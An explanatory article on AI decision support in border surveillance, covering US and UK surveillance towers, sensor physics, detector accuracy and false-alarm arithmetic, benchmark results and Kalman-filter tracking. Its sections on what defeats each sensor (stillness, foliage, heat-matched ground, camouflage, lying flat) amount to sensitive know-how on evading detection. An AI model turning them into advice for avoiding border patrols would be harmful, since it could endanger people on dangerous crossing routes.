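# AI decision support and autonomous robots in border surveillance

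## What a border surveillance system is and how its parts work together

A border surveillance system is a network of sensors, software and staff that a state uses to look for people, vehicles and boats along the border between its official crossing points. The sensors are mounted on towers, balloons and drones or buried in the ground. Software turns their readings into alerts on a map, and a person in a control room decides whether to send a patrol. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, does this work. In the European Union, national border guards do it with support from Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency. Checking travellers and documents at the crossing points is a separate task with its own machines.

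For decades, most cameras in these systems only sent pictures to a screen, and someone had to notice a figure on it before there could be an alert. Agencies are now using software to spot figures instead, adding it one tower at a time.

### One crossing, from radar return to interception

Suppose someone walks north across open desert at night, towards one of the Border Patrol's autonomous surveillance towers, built by the Californian company Anduril Industries. The tower's radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, called radar returns. A boulder's return stays much the same on every sweep, but a walking person's return changes, which shows that something is moving, how far away and in which direction. The system's report that something of interest is present at a place and time is called a detection.

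A radar return gives little information about what the object is, so software turns a camera to the spot. Engineers call this cueing, which means using one sensor's detection to point another sensor or send a robot. Algorithms then analyse the picture. CBP described this sequence in July 2020, when it made the towers a permanent programme.

In these towers, the image analysis ends by classifying the detected object as a human, animal or vehicle, according to Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security*. The article puts a tower's range at 1.5 miles for a person and just over 2.5 for a vehicle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, cites company materials that give 1.7 miles for a person and 2.2 for a vehicle. A circle with a 1.5-mile radius covers about 7 square miles, and on flat ground a person who walks straight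 past the tower at two miles an hour stays within it for an hour and a half.

The system maintains a track for each object, which is a running estimate of where it is and how it is moving. Radar measures distance well, while a camera shows direction and shape. Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. One example is RAPTOR, a border programme listed in a 2024 government inventory of AI uses, which processes radar, infrared and video data to detect and track activity (The Intercept, 2025).

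The track and its alert appear on the operating picture, a shared map of tracks, alerts, sensors and patrols. An operator watches this map and handles alerts, while an agent works in the field. According to Construction Dive's summary of the procedure CBP announced in 2020, Border Patrol agents make the final determination of what the object is and whether it poses a threat. Software may rank alerts or recommend a response, which counts as decision support as long as a person makes the decision.

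If the operator thinks the alert needs a response, a patrol sets out. The track lets the operator choose where the patrol will meet the walker. Border Patrol officials called that choice a tactical advantage, according to *Border Security* (Stana, 2011), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The chain ends with the interception, when agents reach the person.

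Errors at the detection stage can undermine the rest of the process. A false alarm is an alert raised when no object of interest is present. For example, a patrol may drive out and find only a cow. A missed detection occurs when an object of interest is within a sensor's range but produces no alert, so no patrol is sent.

"Autonomous" in the tower's name means that it can carry out specific functions without an operator's continuous command. These functions are scanning, cueing, classification, tracking and alerting, but not sending the patrol.

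### Towers, buried sensors, drones and the command centre

The Border Patrol's older camera masts, which it calls remote video surveillance systems, stand mostly near the border fence. Each usually carries two sets of daylight and infrared cameras and a laser illuminator, and people watch the images. Integrated fixed towers, which EFF finds only in Arizona, combine cameras with radar. They can spot a person much farther away than Anduril's towers can, at up to 7.5 miles according to EFF or 6.2 miles according to Defense Daily. Their radar registers movement automatically, but CBP planning papers revealed by The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) describe the surveillance technology then in use as relying on staff to observe and relay what the sensors pick up.

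An autonomous tower sends an alert without anyone first having to spot the movement on a screen. Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020) reported that Anduril's version runs off-grid on renewable power and that agents can take it down or set it up within two hours, so the agency can move it when crossing routes shift. In some newer designs, including one the contractor GDIT presented in March 2026, the image recognition runs on a computer in the tower. Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* explains that these towers no longer have to send full-quality video to human monitors, so they can use a satellite link instead of a microwave one. They can therefore be placed in remote areas where a microwave link is hard to build.

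Away from the towers, agents bury sensors that detect footsteps, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026). Contractors also lay fibre-optic cable that senses movement in the ground above it. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that software analyses the cable's signal too. Coda Story lists tethered balloons that carry radar at 15,000 feet and large Predator B drones that carry radar and video.

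Agents use small drones far more casually. *Border Patrol*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that CBP teams had flown them about 23,952 times in the 2025 fiscal year as of June, for 9,620 hours and 7,926 "assists". That averages 24 minutes a flight and one assist for every three flights, though the range of outcomes counted as an "assist" is not stated. These flights need a team on the spot. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) cites procurement records of 6 November showing that the Border Patrol is now considering drones that wait in docking stations and launch within five minutes, ideally three, of an alert from a tower or ground sensor. The alert would cue a drone instead of a camera. CBP has not decided to buy any of these drones.

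Ground robots and uncrewed boats are less well documented. EFF's *Surveillance Technology at the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2024) lists four-legged robots among CBP's plans for the coming decade. A CBP spokesperson told Inside Unmanned Systems that the agency was exploring maritime drones, and FedScoop found an autonomous underwater vehicle on the agency's list of AI uses.

All these readings are supposed to be combined into one operating picture in a command centre, but in the United States this happens only in part. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that CBP's programme to put the Border Patrol's sensors on a common map received no funding in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and had effectively paused. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, has since made it part of the tower programme under a new name, OPTIC. Meanwhile, some autonomous towers use Lattice, Anduril's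 software for merging data from separate systems, and CBP officials told GAO they were optimistic that it could serve until a more complete system is ready.

### From watched cameras to automatic alerts

The US government put staffed watchtowers along the border in the 1930s and began trying remote cameras in the mid-1990s. In 1997 the immigration service launched a programme of towers, ground sensors and databases. The DHS inspector general, quoted by EFF, later found that the programme led to few apprehensions relative to the number of detections, sent agents to investigate legitimate activity and used up staff time on video and sensor alerts. Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, told The Markup that for more than 20 years ground sensors were supposed to turn cameras towards a footstep automatically, "but the technology never seemed to work".

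The largest attempt was the Secure Border Initiative Network, or SBInet, which CBP began developing in 2005 with Boeing as its main contractor. The plan was to build a "virtual fence" along the entire border with Mexico. Towers with radar and cameras would send data to a central place, where Border Patrol agents would sit at workstations around the clock. After five years and nearly $1 billion, the system covered 53 of Arizona's 387 border miles, according to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011). Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme in January 2011. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *After SBINet* (2011), she said SBInet could not provide "a single, integrated border security technology solution".

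SBInet's users had a higher opinion of it than its auditors did. It left 15 working sensor towers in Arizona and 10 communication towers to relay their signals. Border Patrol officials told Stana that these gave them continuous surveillance where they had had none. Operators could also check whether a ground sensor's alarm needed a response before they sent someone to look. The officials acknowledged that hills left gaps, that the radar performed poorly in bad weather and that new sensors were expensive to add. After cancelling SBInet, DHS continued to pair radar with cameras, but it stopped trying to use one design along a whole border and bought different towers for different terrain. EFF notes that this left DHS with systems from rival vendors that could not exchange data.

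Anduril began with a pilot scheme on the Mexican border. Over one ten-week period, its towers helped officials catch 55 people, according to earlier reporting cited by 404 Media. By July 2020, CBP had 60 of the towers and planned to buy 140 more, according to Defense Daily. The rest of the network changed more slowly. When CBP briefed contractors in January 2024, only one of the 12 components in its plan for border command and communications was autonomous, by The Markup's count, and the agency was aiming for nine.

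### How large the systems are

GAO's June 2026 assessment puts the number of towers now in place at 803 on one page and 830 on the next, and GAO does not explain the difference. EFF's analysis of the assessment uses 830. The plan is for about 2,300 towers by March 2034, which fits the lower figure, since officials described the increase as 1,497 new towers on top of the 803. These 1,497 are long-range autonomous towers for coastal and maritime areas. CBP had not begun testing its future towers when GAO reviewed the programme. EFF's own map, built from public records, satellite images and road trips, showed 585 towers in January 2026.

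Most of the money comes from the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. Defense One reports that the law provides $2.7 billion for surveillance technology on the land and sea borders, and CBP officials told GAO that they expected about $1 billion for the towers. For 2026, DHS planned to upgrade 148 existing towers with AI and add 50 new ones. Santana reports that the same law lets CBP buy only autonomous towers, a term the law itself defines. The government also plans to use sensors and towers instead of a wall on roughly 535 of the border's 2,000 miles, because the terrain there is so rough. The $46 billion in Santana's title is the budget for the whole "smart wall", including steel, rather than for surveillance alone.

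Britain uses Anduril towers to look for small boats in the Channel. The Migrants' Rights Network, a campaign group, and the researcher Samuel Story identified eight working towers on the English coast between Hastings and Margate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI surveillance towers place migrants in even greater jeopardy*. The towers are 5.5 metres tall and carry radar, thermal cameras and daylight cameras. Their range is nine miles, six times the range Popular Science gives for detecting a person on land. A boat is larger than a person, and the sea has no ridges to block the view.

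### The agencies' case for automation

In its planning papers, CBP attributes missed detections to boredom among agents who spend long shifts in front of computers. Texas had a similar problem with volunteers. In 2006 the state spent $5 million on border cameras, streamed the video online and invited citizens to keep watch. Three years later, according to Defense One, traffic to the site had dropped consistently because miles of empty border are dull to look at. CBP wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of people it needs at screens, which would free agents for the field. CBP has been short of staff on the Canadian border, where GAO found that it added surveillance technology between fiscal years 2019 and 2024 while the number of agents fell, and that it employed fewer of the specialists who monitor the equipment than its own target required.

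If each new camera needs some of an operator's attention, the number of operators an agency can pay limits how much border it can watch. Towers that need attention only when something moves let the same number of operators watch more of the border. CBP says drones fill the gap between fixed towers and crewed aircraft.

Officials also say that the technology protects their own staff. The Intercept (2024) quotes the Border Patrol on "keeping front-line personnel safer", and SBInet's users had told Stana that the system made agents safer when responding to possible threats. An operator watching a group on camera can tell a patrol how many people are in it before the patrol arrives.

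The remaining claim is that earlier detection means earlier rescue, though an alert helps an injured person only if someone acts on it. Colleen Putzel-Kavanaugh, an analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, told The Markup that remote towers and mobile phones had helped the Border Patrol reach migrants who were hurt, ill or dehydrated. Migrants' Rights Network's *The UK's AI Borders* calls the life-saving argument a "humanitarian guise". *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) reports that people have died near the towers.

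Critics fear that the software will miss or misjudge people, that operators will come to assume no one is there when it raises no alert, and that more surveillance will push people onto deadlier crossing routes. They also ask who is responsible when part of the system fails, and what happens to images of people who live beside a surveillance tower.

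## Detection and classification of people in sensor data

Software can find a person only if that person changes a sensor's reading more than the surroundings do. Someone walking over bare ground on a cool night easily meets this condition, but the same person lying under a bush at noon in July may not. Later processing cannot recover a signal that the sensor never received.

### What each sensor measures and what defeats it

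Radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. It detects motion through the Doppler effect, a small change in the echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves towards or away from the antenna. The change equals twice the object's speed divided by the wavelength. A person approaching a radar with 3-centimetre waves at 1.5 metres a second changes the frequency by 100 cycles a second. A person who walks across the beam, staying the same distance from the antenna, produces almost no change apart from that caused by the swing of their arms and legs, and a person who stands still produces none.

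Branches in the wind, falling rain and waves all move and reflect radar, producing unwanted echoes called clutter. At sea, clutter is a serious problem because an inflatable boat reflects little energy and can disappear among the echoes from rough water. Hills block the radar beam, and leaves weaken it. Leaves weaken longer wavelengths less, but these need a larger antenna to give the same precision in direction.

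Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so they need no light. They work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres, which pass through air well. To detect a person, they need a temperature difference between the person and the background, but on a summer afternoon desert rock can be as warm as skin or clothing. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report on predicting what people can make out through a camera, illustrate the problem with a tank, which stands out while its engine and wheels are hot. Once it has cooled, the operator has to turn up the gain, which also amplifies the detector's noise. Fog and heavy rain weaken the radiation before it reaches the camera, and leaves block it.

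Daylight cameras record reflected light, so they show colour and fine detail that thermal cameras lack. They fail in the dark because the signal falls in proportion to the light collected, while the noise falls only with the square root of that light, so a hundredth of the light leaves a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. Haze lowers contrast by scattering sunlight into the lens. People who want to cross unseen also have good reason to wear camouflage or earth-toned clothes, which *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) describes as hard to tell from natural ground in pictures taken from high up.

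A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back, which takes 33 millionths of a second when the object is 5 kilometres away. One pulse gives one distance and does not identify the object. A lidar sweeps many pulses across a scene to build up its shape in three dimensions. From the air, some pulses reach the ground through gaps between leaves, but the gaps change as the aircraft moves. Two scans of an empty wood therefore differ, which makes it hard to find a new arrival by comparing them. Dust, fog and rain also scatter the pulses.

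Buried vibration sensors typically contain a magnet and a coil. When the ground moves, one shifts against the other and generates a small voltage. A walking person produces a regular series of pulses, roughly two a second. Loose sand damps these pulses within a short distance. Cattle, lorries, heavy rain and tree roots moved by the wind also shake the ground.

A tower carries more than one sensor because their weaknesses only partly overlap. Radar works in darkness, and a thermal camera can detect people whether or not they are moving. Dense foliage and ridges, however, block almost all of the sensors.

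### From pixels to a labelled box

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, stored as one number per pixel in a thermal image and three in a colour image. Most image detectors are neural networks, many of which pass small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. The first layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a head above shoulders. At many places in the picture, the network outputs the corners of a box and a score between 0 and 1 for each type of object. The type with the highest score becomes the label.

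Developers train a detector's neural network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each person. The trained network usually draws several overlapping boxes around one person and scores each, so many detectors keep the highest-scoring box and delete those that overlap it heavily. Developers can calibrate the scores so that nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 contain a person, but the calibration holds only for pictures like those used to check it. Without calibration, the share may be higher or lower.

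Distant people are hard to detect because detectors commonly shrink a large image before analysing it. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) measured this effect with a drone and YOLO11n, a small, widely used detector. From 117 metres up, the detector had to find a person walking along a trail, and it succeeded if the person was among its 16 highest-scoring points. When the whole high-resolution frame was shrunk to 640 pixels, the detector succeeded in 1.8% of frames. Cutting the frame into 24 full-resolution tiles raised this to 92% but took 24 times the computation. At 9 metres, the detector succeeded in 69% of frames with shrinking and 4% with tiling. A border tower has to detect people at every distance, so no single setting will suit it.

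### The threshold and the rarity of people

The system issues an alert when a score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Three quantities measure its accuracy at that threshold. The detection probability, also called recall, is the share of people within the sensor's reach whom the system reports. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports as people, although image researchers often count false alarms per picture instead. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

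Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more people. Reducing both errors requires a better detector or a better signal.

Precision also depends on how rare people are, and the effect is larger than most readers would guess. Take an illustrative tower that examines 2,000 moving objects a day, 10 of them people. It catches 95% of the people, which gives 9.5 true alerts on an average day. It wrongly flags 2% of the other 1,990 objects, which gives about 40 false alerts. So only 19% of its alerts are right, although both error rates sound low. If p is the proportion of people among the objects, d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate, then

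precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table varies the same invented tower.

| Case | People passing | People missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarm rate | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 19% |
| 95% detection, 0.2% false alarm rate | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 70% |
| 80% detection, 0.2% false alarm rate | 10 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| First tower on a quiet day | 1 | 0.05 | 40 | 2% |
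| First tower on a busy day | 100 | 5 | 38 | 71% |

The second row shows what a better detector might achieve. The third is closer to what happens when an agency keeps its current detector and raises the threshold. The operator gets nearly the same relief, but the tower misses four times as many people. The operator wouldn't notice the additional misses, because a missed person triggers no alert.

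The last two rows use the same detector and threshold as the first. A vendor who measured precision on a busy stretch of border could report 71%, while an agency that installed the tower in a quiet valley would get 2%, so a precision figure means little without the number of people who passed. An operator responsible for 20 towers like the one in the first row would receive about 800 false alerts a day.

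### Why detection range exceeds classification range

In 1958 John Johnson, working on night-vision equipment for the US Army, had observers look at scale models of military vehicles through image intensifiers. He also showed them patterns of dark and light bars and recorded the finest bars they could separate. He could then express a task's difficulty as the number of these bar pairs, or cycles, that would fit across the target. The figures usually quoted from his work, known as the Johnson criteria, are 1 cycle to detect that something is there, 4 to recognise its type, such as a tank or a truck, and about 6.4 to identify the model. In border surveillance, recognising corresponds to classification, such as telling a person from a cow. Identifying would mean finer distinctions, such as whether the person is carrying a rifle or a stick.

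A cycle has a dark half and a light half, so a digital camera needs at least two pixels to capture it. Detection therefore requires 2 pixels, recognition 8 and identification about 13. The camera vendor Infiniti Optics, in *What is the “Detection” Rating in DRI for Thermal Infrared Cameras?*, also uses two pixels for detection and describes a target at detection range as "little more than a speck".

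If each pixel of a camera covers an angle of 50 microradians (millionths of a radian), it spans 25 centimetres at a distance of 5 kilometres. A person 0.75 metres across then fills 3 pixels, which is enough to detect something but not to tell what it is. At 1.5 kilometres the person fills 10 pixels, enough to recognise a human being but not to identify what they are holding. Such a camera has a detection range of 7.5 kilometres, where the person fills 2 pixels, and a recognition range of 1.9 kilometres, where the person fills about 8. A longer lens increases both ranges but keeps the ratio between them at about four to one.

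Published figures for border towers show a similar gap. EFF reports that some of CBP's towers can automatically detect and track objects up to 7.5 miles away, but can help agents classify them only up to 3 miles away. Anduril advertises a range of 7.5 miles for its 80-foot extended-range tower, but only "5+ miles autonomously" (Macey, 2024, *Autonomous Surveillance Tower System Developed for U.S. Customs & Border Protection*). Radar widens the gap further because it can detect a moving object that covers less than one pixel of the camera's image.

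Even the shorter figure needs careful interpretation. Johnson's numbers describe a 50% chance of success, so an observer using a camera at its rated detection range misses half the targets. The numbers also assume that the observer has unlimited time to look, as *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* explains. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found the criteria too optimistic for noisy pictures, and unreliable for digital cameras and processed images, because they are based only on the finest visible detail. Their replacement accounts for how well the observer can see contrast at every level of detail. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, add that researchers have done little to test how much human observers vary. All of this work concerns people looking at screens. A neural network may need more or fewer pixels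 than a trained observer, which can only be determined by testing that network.

Posture also affects range. Johnson measured a target by roughly the smaller of its height and width. Someone lying flat, viewed from a distant tower, presents about 30 centimetres of height, which at 1.5 kilometres is 4 pixels instead of 10. The recognition range in the example drops from 1.9 kilometres to 750 metres. Under a later version of the criteria, which uses the square root of the visible area, the range for a long, thin shape still drops, but by less.

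### How well test scores carry over to new places

Most public collections of aerial images in which only people are labelled come from search and rescue, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Detection scores on these collections are based on drone images of hikers and volunteers seen from above. The scores below show how much a detector's performance can change with its surroundings, but they don't estimate how well a border tower works, because a tower's cameras point sideways across a plain and it runs different software.

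Venkat and Anjali, of the company Numberz.ai, used 2,898 thermal images with 12,312 labelled people from a public drone dataset. Frames recorded seconds apart are almost identical, and the dataset's published split puts frames from every recording block in both the training and test sets. They therefore kept whole blocks out of training and tested on those. YOLO11n found 54.5% of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per image. In an exploratory comparison, a much smaller detector of their own found 32.7% of people under the published split and 12.3% on held-out blocks. The two tests also differed in other ways, so shared footage may not explain the whole drop, but a buyer who saw only the published-split result would expect more than twice the detection rate measured on held-out blocks.

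A tower takes many pictures of the same walker, which raises the chance of detecting them at least once. But misses tend to repeat, because the walker's clothing, their posture and the bush in the way stay the same from one picture to the next. Three pictures therefore raise the detection rate from 54.5% to something less than the 91% expected if misses were independent.

Thresholds set at one place also work poorly at others. Venkat and Anjali tested YOLO11n on colour pictures from mountain searches at 15 locations. They set its threshold at one place to allow a fixed number of false alarms per picture, then kept it unchanged. At new places, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. If the illustrative tower's false alarm rate rose by those factors, its false alerts would rise from 40 a day to between 68 and 135, and the share of correct alerts would fall from 19% to between 12% and 7%.

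In another test, the drone sent its 16 most promising image crops to a larger network on the ground, which scored them again. This raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%. False alarms fell at some locations and rose at others, so the larger network did not solve the problem of using a threshold from one site at another.

The widest gap between test and field performance comes from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. In 2023 Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy reported running a detector on 18,759 frames from that search. The detector had found 84% of people in the mountain-search collection. On the frames from the Wu-Murad search, Venkat and Anjali recount, it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

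### Darkness, glare and dust

In *AegisBench*, two high-school students, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), tested how bad conditions affect colour-camera detectors. They trained three detectors of different design on two search-and-rescue image collections and set each detector's threshold on clear pictures, as an agency would have to before a flight. Then they altered the test pictures to imitate smoke, dust, rain, glare, blur and low light, at three strengths each. They used the usual rule for counting a detection, which requires the area shared by its box and the true box to be at least half of the area the two cover together.

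On clear pictures the detectors found between 75% and 89% of people. In a simulated dim dusk, with about a twentieth of the light, none of the three found anyone in either collection. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a measure covering every possible threshold also fell almost to zero. The students then tested one detector on 300 real night pictures from another drone collection, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures showed city scenes, unlike the training pictures, so darkness may account for only part of the failure. Training on artificially darkened pictures raised the best detector's detection rate from zero to 19% in the simulated dusk, but on the real night pictures it found 4 people instead of 2.

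In the lower-altitude collection, one detector found 86% of people in heavy simulated rain but only 6% in heavy dust, which matters more than rain in a desert. Glare caused fewer missed detections but raised another detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, cutting its precision from 97% to 51%. An operator would notice the glare quickly. Dusk is worse because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, the screen looks the same when nobody is there as when the detector has stopped working.

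Border towers carry thermal cameras for this reason, and the dusk result does not apply to them. Thermal cameras perform worse when the ground reaches body temperature, and good scores from a cool night are little evidence of how well they work in those conditions.

### People lying still and people in groups

Training datasets mostly show people standing and walking, because that is what people mostly do in front of cameras. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this in *ForestPersons*. They filmed volunteers standing, sitting and lying in woods, from the height a small drone would fly beneath the trees, and labelled 204,078 human figures in 96,482 colour images. They report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and rewards accurately placed boxes.

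Faster R-CNN, an older standard detector, scored 58 on standing people and 42 on people lying down when it was trained only on standing people. When Kim and colleagues trained it on all three postures, it scored 63 on standing people and 61 on people lying down. The gap therefore came largely from the training pictures, and developers can reduce it by adding pictures of the missing postures. Season had an even larger effect. A detector trained only on winter pictures scored 62 in winter and 19 in summer, when leaves were out. Training on pictures from every season raised the summer score to 66.

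A change in viewpoint caused even more difficulty. The same type of detector, trained on the mountain-search pictures taken from high above, scored 35 on test pictures from the same set and 0.2 on the pictures taken in the woods. The detector that Kim and colleagues trained on their own pictures did much better, scoring 61 on new footage from a real small drone.

People who keep still remain hard to detect from higher up. Venkat and Anjali filmed one person in ordinary clothes who lay in the open, sat by a tree and sat half under branches, from heights of 60 to 117 metres. With the best detector setting, the person was among the 16 highest-scoring points in at most 7.5% of frames. When the same person wore a bright vest, this rose to as much as 100% of frames from 90 metres and 95% from 60. The test used one site and a colour camera. Posture, height and cover all changed together, so the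 test cannot show which of them reduced detection. A border tower has a further difficulty, because a person who has collapsed no longer produces the radar echo that would have pointed the camera at them.

Groups are easier to detect than single people but harder to classify. At 5 kilometres, a half-metre gap between two walkers spans 2 pixels in the earlier example's camera image, and any blur closes it. Several people then appear as one shape wider than it is tall, and agents have reported that a tower's software classed groups as cattle. At shorter range, the step that deletes overlapping boxes can remove the box around a person standing partly behind another, making the count too low. The scores above combine results for individual figures and do not show how often a detector gets a whole group right.

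### Finding people through foliage

Much of the European Union's eastern land border runs through forest, so the EU funded FOLDOUT, a research project on detecting people through foliage. The project's own description, in Tiedejatutkimus.fi's *Through-foliage detection, including in the outermost regions of the EU*, calls this "an unsolved important part of border surveillance". Leaves partly hide a body and break up what remains visible into scattered patches, none of which looks like a person. *Video-based Detection Algorithms in FOLDOUT* (2022) reports that the best neural-network detectors of the time performed inadequately when this fragmentation was moderate or heavy. FOLDOUT therefore combined many sensors, including thermal cameras, lidar and devices that pick up sound and ground vibration. The project tested the system in Bulgaria, Greece, Finland and French Guiana, according to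 CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

A German manhunt shows how poor the available detection thresholds can be when searching under trees. In April 2025 a man suspected of murdering a family in the village of Weitefeld vanished, and police believed he had fled into the nearby forest. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner et al., 2026) describes how an aircraft photographed the woods from about 300 metres, at 4 centimetres per pixel. About 160 volunteers searched 10,659 of the pictures and marked 405 objects that looked out of place, such as tarpaulins, barrels and possible shelters. Police checked 238 of these on foot, but none led to the suspect, who had died in an underground concrete pipe a short distance from where the flight plan ended.

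The researchers then ran automatic methods on the same pictures. Neural networks that look for anything unusual found less than 30% of the marked objects, and fewer than 3.5% of the pixels they flagged belonged to an object. Simpler methods based on colour statistics found nearly all the objects, but more than 99% of the pixels they flagged were wrong. An agency relying on these methods would either miss most of the objects or have to check most of the forest. The neural networks had no training on forest pictures and might do better with it. But YOLOv12, a detector that the researchers did train on the marked objects, detected none of them with more than 2.6% confidence.

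The best field result came from a different approach, which combines many images into one before running a detector. A drone takes thermal images as it flies along a line, and software aligns them at ground level and averages them. A leaf several metres above the ground appears in a different place in each image and blurs away, while a warm body on the ground stays in place and becomes clearer. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) isolates the benefit of these changing viewpoints in a computer-generated forest. David Schedl, Indrajit Kurmi and Oliver Bimber tested the method in real forest and reported in 2021 that, over 17 trials, their drone located 38 of the 42 people hidden there and raised one false alert on its planned routes.

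That is a detection rate of 90% under trees with hardly any false alarms. None of the automatic methods tried on the Weitefeld pictures achieved both. Venkat and Anjali list the conditions for this result. The drone flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre a second, the people had to keep still and be warmer than the ground, and the software needed the camera's exact position for every image. Unlike radar, the method therefore works best on someone who has stopped moving, so it suits a search for an injured person better than a watch for people on the move. It is also slow, since eight flights covered about 6 hectares, roughly 1/300 of the open ground within 1.5 miles of a single tower.

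## Tracking a target across several sensors

Even a perfect detector would give an operator only a list of places and times. Ten detections in a minute may mean that one person set off the sensor ten times or that ten people each set it off once. Tracking software estimates which detections came from the same object. For each object it keeps a track, which contains an identifying number, estimates of position, speed and direction, the uncertainty of those estimates, and often a type, such as person or vehicle. Operators need the identifying numbers to count people.

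### The tracking loop

Most trackers repeat four steps whenever new sensor data arrive. They first predict where each tracked object should be now, given its last position and speed. A person walking along a fence at 1.5 metres a second, last detected at the 97-metre mark, should be at the 100-metre mark two seconds later. Uncertainty about the position grows during this step because the person may have slowed down or turned.

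The software then matches the new detections to existing tracks and rejects implausible pairs. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (Cheng and Cao, 2025) matches a detection to a track only if both have the same object type, so a car cannot continue a pedestrian's track. Next, the software updates each matched track by combining the predicted position with the measured one.

Finally, the software starts and drops tracks. A detection that matches no existing track may start a new one, although many trackers wait for several detections in a row before confirming it. Waiting removes most of the clutter but delays the alert. The software also drops a track that goes unmatched for too long. Suppose it does so after three misses in a row. If the detector finds a person on 80% of scans and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person on any three given scans is 0.8%. At a detection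 rate of 50%, the chance is 12.5%. If the detector finds the person again after the track has ended, the software assigns a new number, and the operator may count two people.

### How the update combines a prediction with a reading

The standard way to update a track is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the update is a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. The weights depend on each estimate's variance, which is its average squared error. The square root of the variance gives a typical error, so a variance of 25 square metres means a typical error of 5 metres.

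For a position along a single line, let x be the predicted position with variance P, and z the sensor's reading with variance R. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the update as

K = P / (P + R)

new position = x + K × (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

K is called the Kalman gain. It is the fraction of the gap between prediction and reading by which the software moves its estimate.

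A tower stands one kilometre from the person walking along the fence, facing the fence. The person's predicted position is 100 metres along it, with a variance of 25. The tower's radar measures 108 metres. This reading has a variance of 100 because the fence runs across the radar's line of sight, and radar measures direction less accurately than distance. The gain is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading. The new position is 101.6 metres, with a variance of 20.

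The camera, which measures direction better, then gives 103 metres with a variance of 4. The gain is now 20/24, or 0.83. The estimate moves to about 102.8 metres and its variance drops to 3.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.8 metres.

The radar reading differed from the prediction by 8 metres and moved the estimate by 1.6 metres, while the camera reading differed from the updated estimate by only 1.4 metres but moved it by almost 1.2. An 8-metre gap is unremarkable for a radar with a typical error of 10 metres, so it is weak evidence that the prediction was wrong. The final estimate weights each source in proportion to one divided by its variance, which gives the camera 83% of the weight, the prediction 13% and the radar 3%.

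Pei and colleagues prove that these weights give the smallest variance of any weighted average, as long as the errors are uncorrelated and no source is systematically off. They also show that fusing the readings one at a time gives the same answer as fusing them all at once. A tracker can therefore use each reading as it arrives and keep only the latest estimate.

The fused estimate's smaller variance means that its error is smaller on average, but on a given occasion it can still be further from the truth than an estimate from one source. *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) works through an example with two estimates whose variances have the same four-to-one ratio as those of the radar reading and the prediction. The fused estimate is closer to the truth than the noisier source in roughly three cases out of four.

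### Two people whose paths cross

The Kalman update assumes that the reading came from the person being tracked. Deciding which detection belongs to which track is called data association. Matching the closest pair first can produce the wrong matches. Suppose the software predicts two walkers at 100 and 104 metres, and the new detections are at 103 and 108. The closest pair is the second walker and the detection at 103, but this leaves the first walker with a detection 8 metres away. Many trackers, including Cheng and Cao's, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Here it matches the first walker to the detection at 103 and the second to the detection at 108, for a total of 7 metres instead of 9.

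No rule for matching positions to tracks can settle every case. Suppose one person is walking east along a path and another is walking west. They meet, and a moment later one person is walking away to the east and one to the west. They may have passed each other, or both may have turned back, and the positions on the map are the same either way. A tracker that predicts steady motion will conclude that they passed. If they in fact turned back, each person now has the other's track number, which engineers call an identity swap. An operator who had marked one of them as injured, or as carrying a rifle, would now be following the wrong person, and nothing on the map would show the error.

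When people meet, tracking software can use colour video to compare their clothes before and after, which helps it tell them apart. At night it has less to compare, because individuals are much harder to identify in thermal images than in colour ones (*Enhancing Thermal MOT*, 2024). Boats look different from the side and from behind, and *USVTrack* (2025), a collection of radar and camera recordings from inland waterways, lists identity swaps caused by changes of viewpoint among the critical problems that remain.

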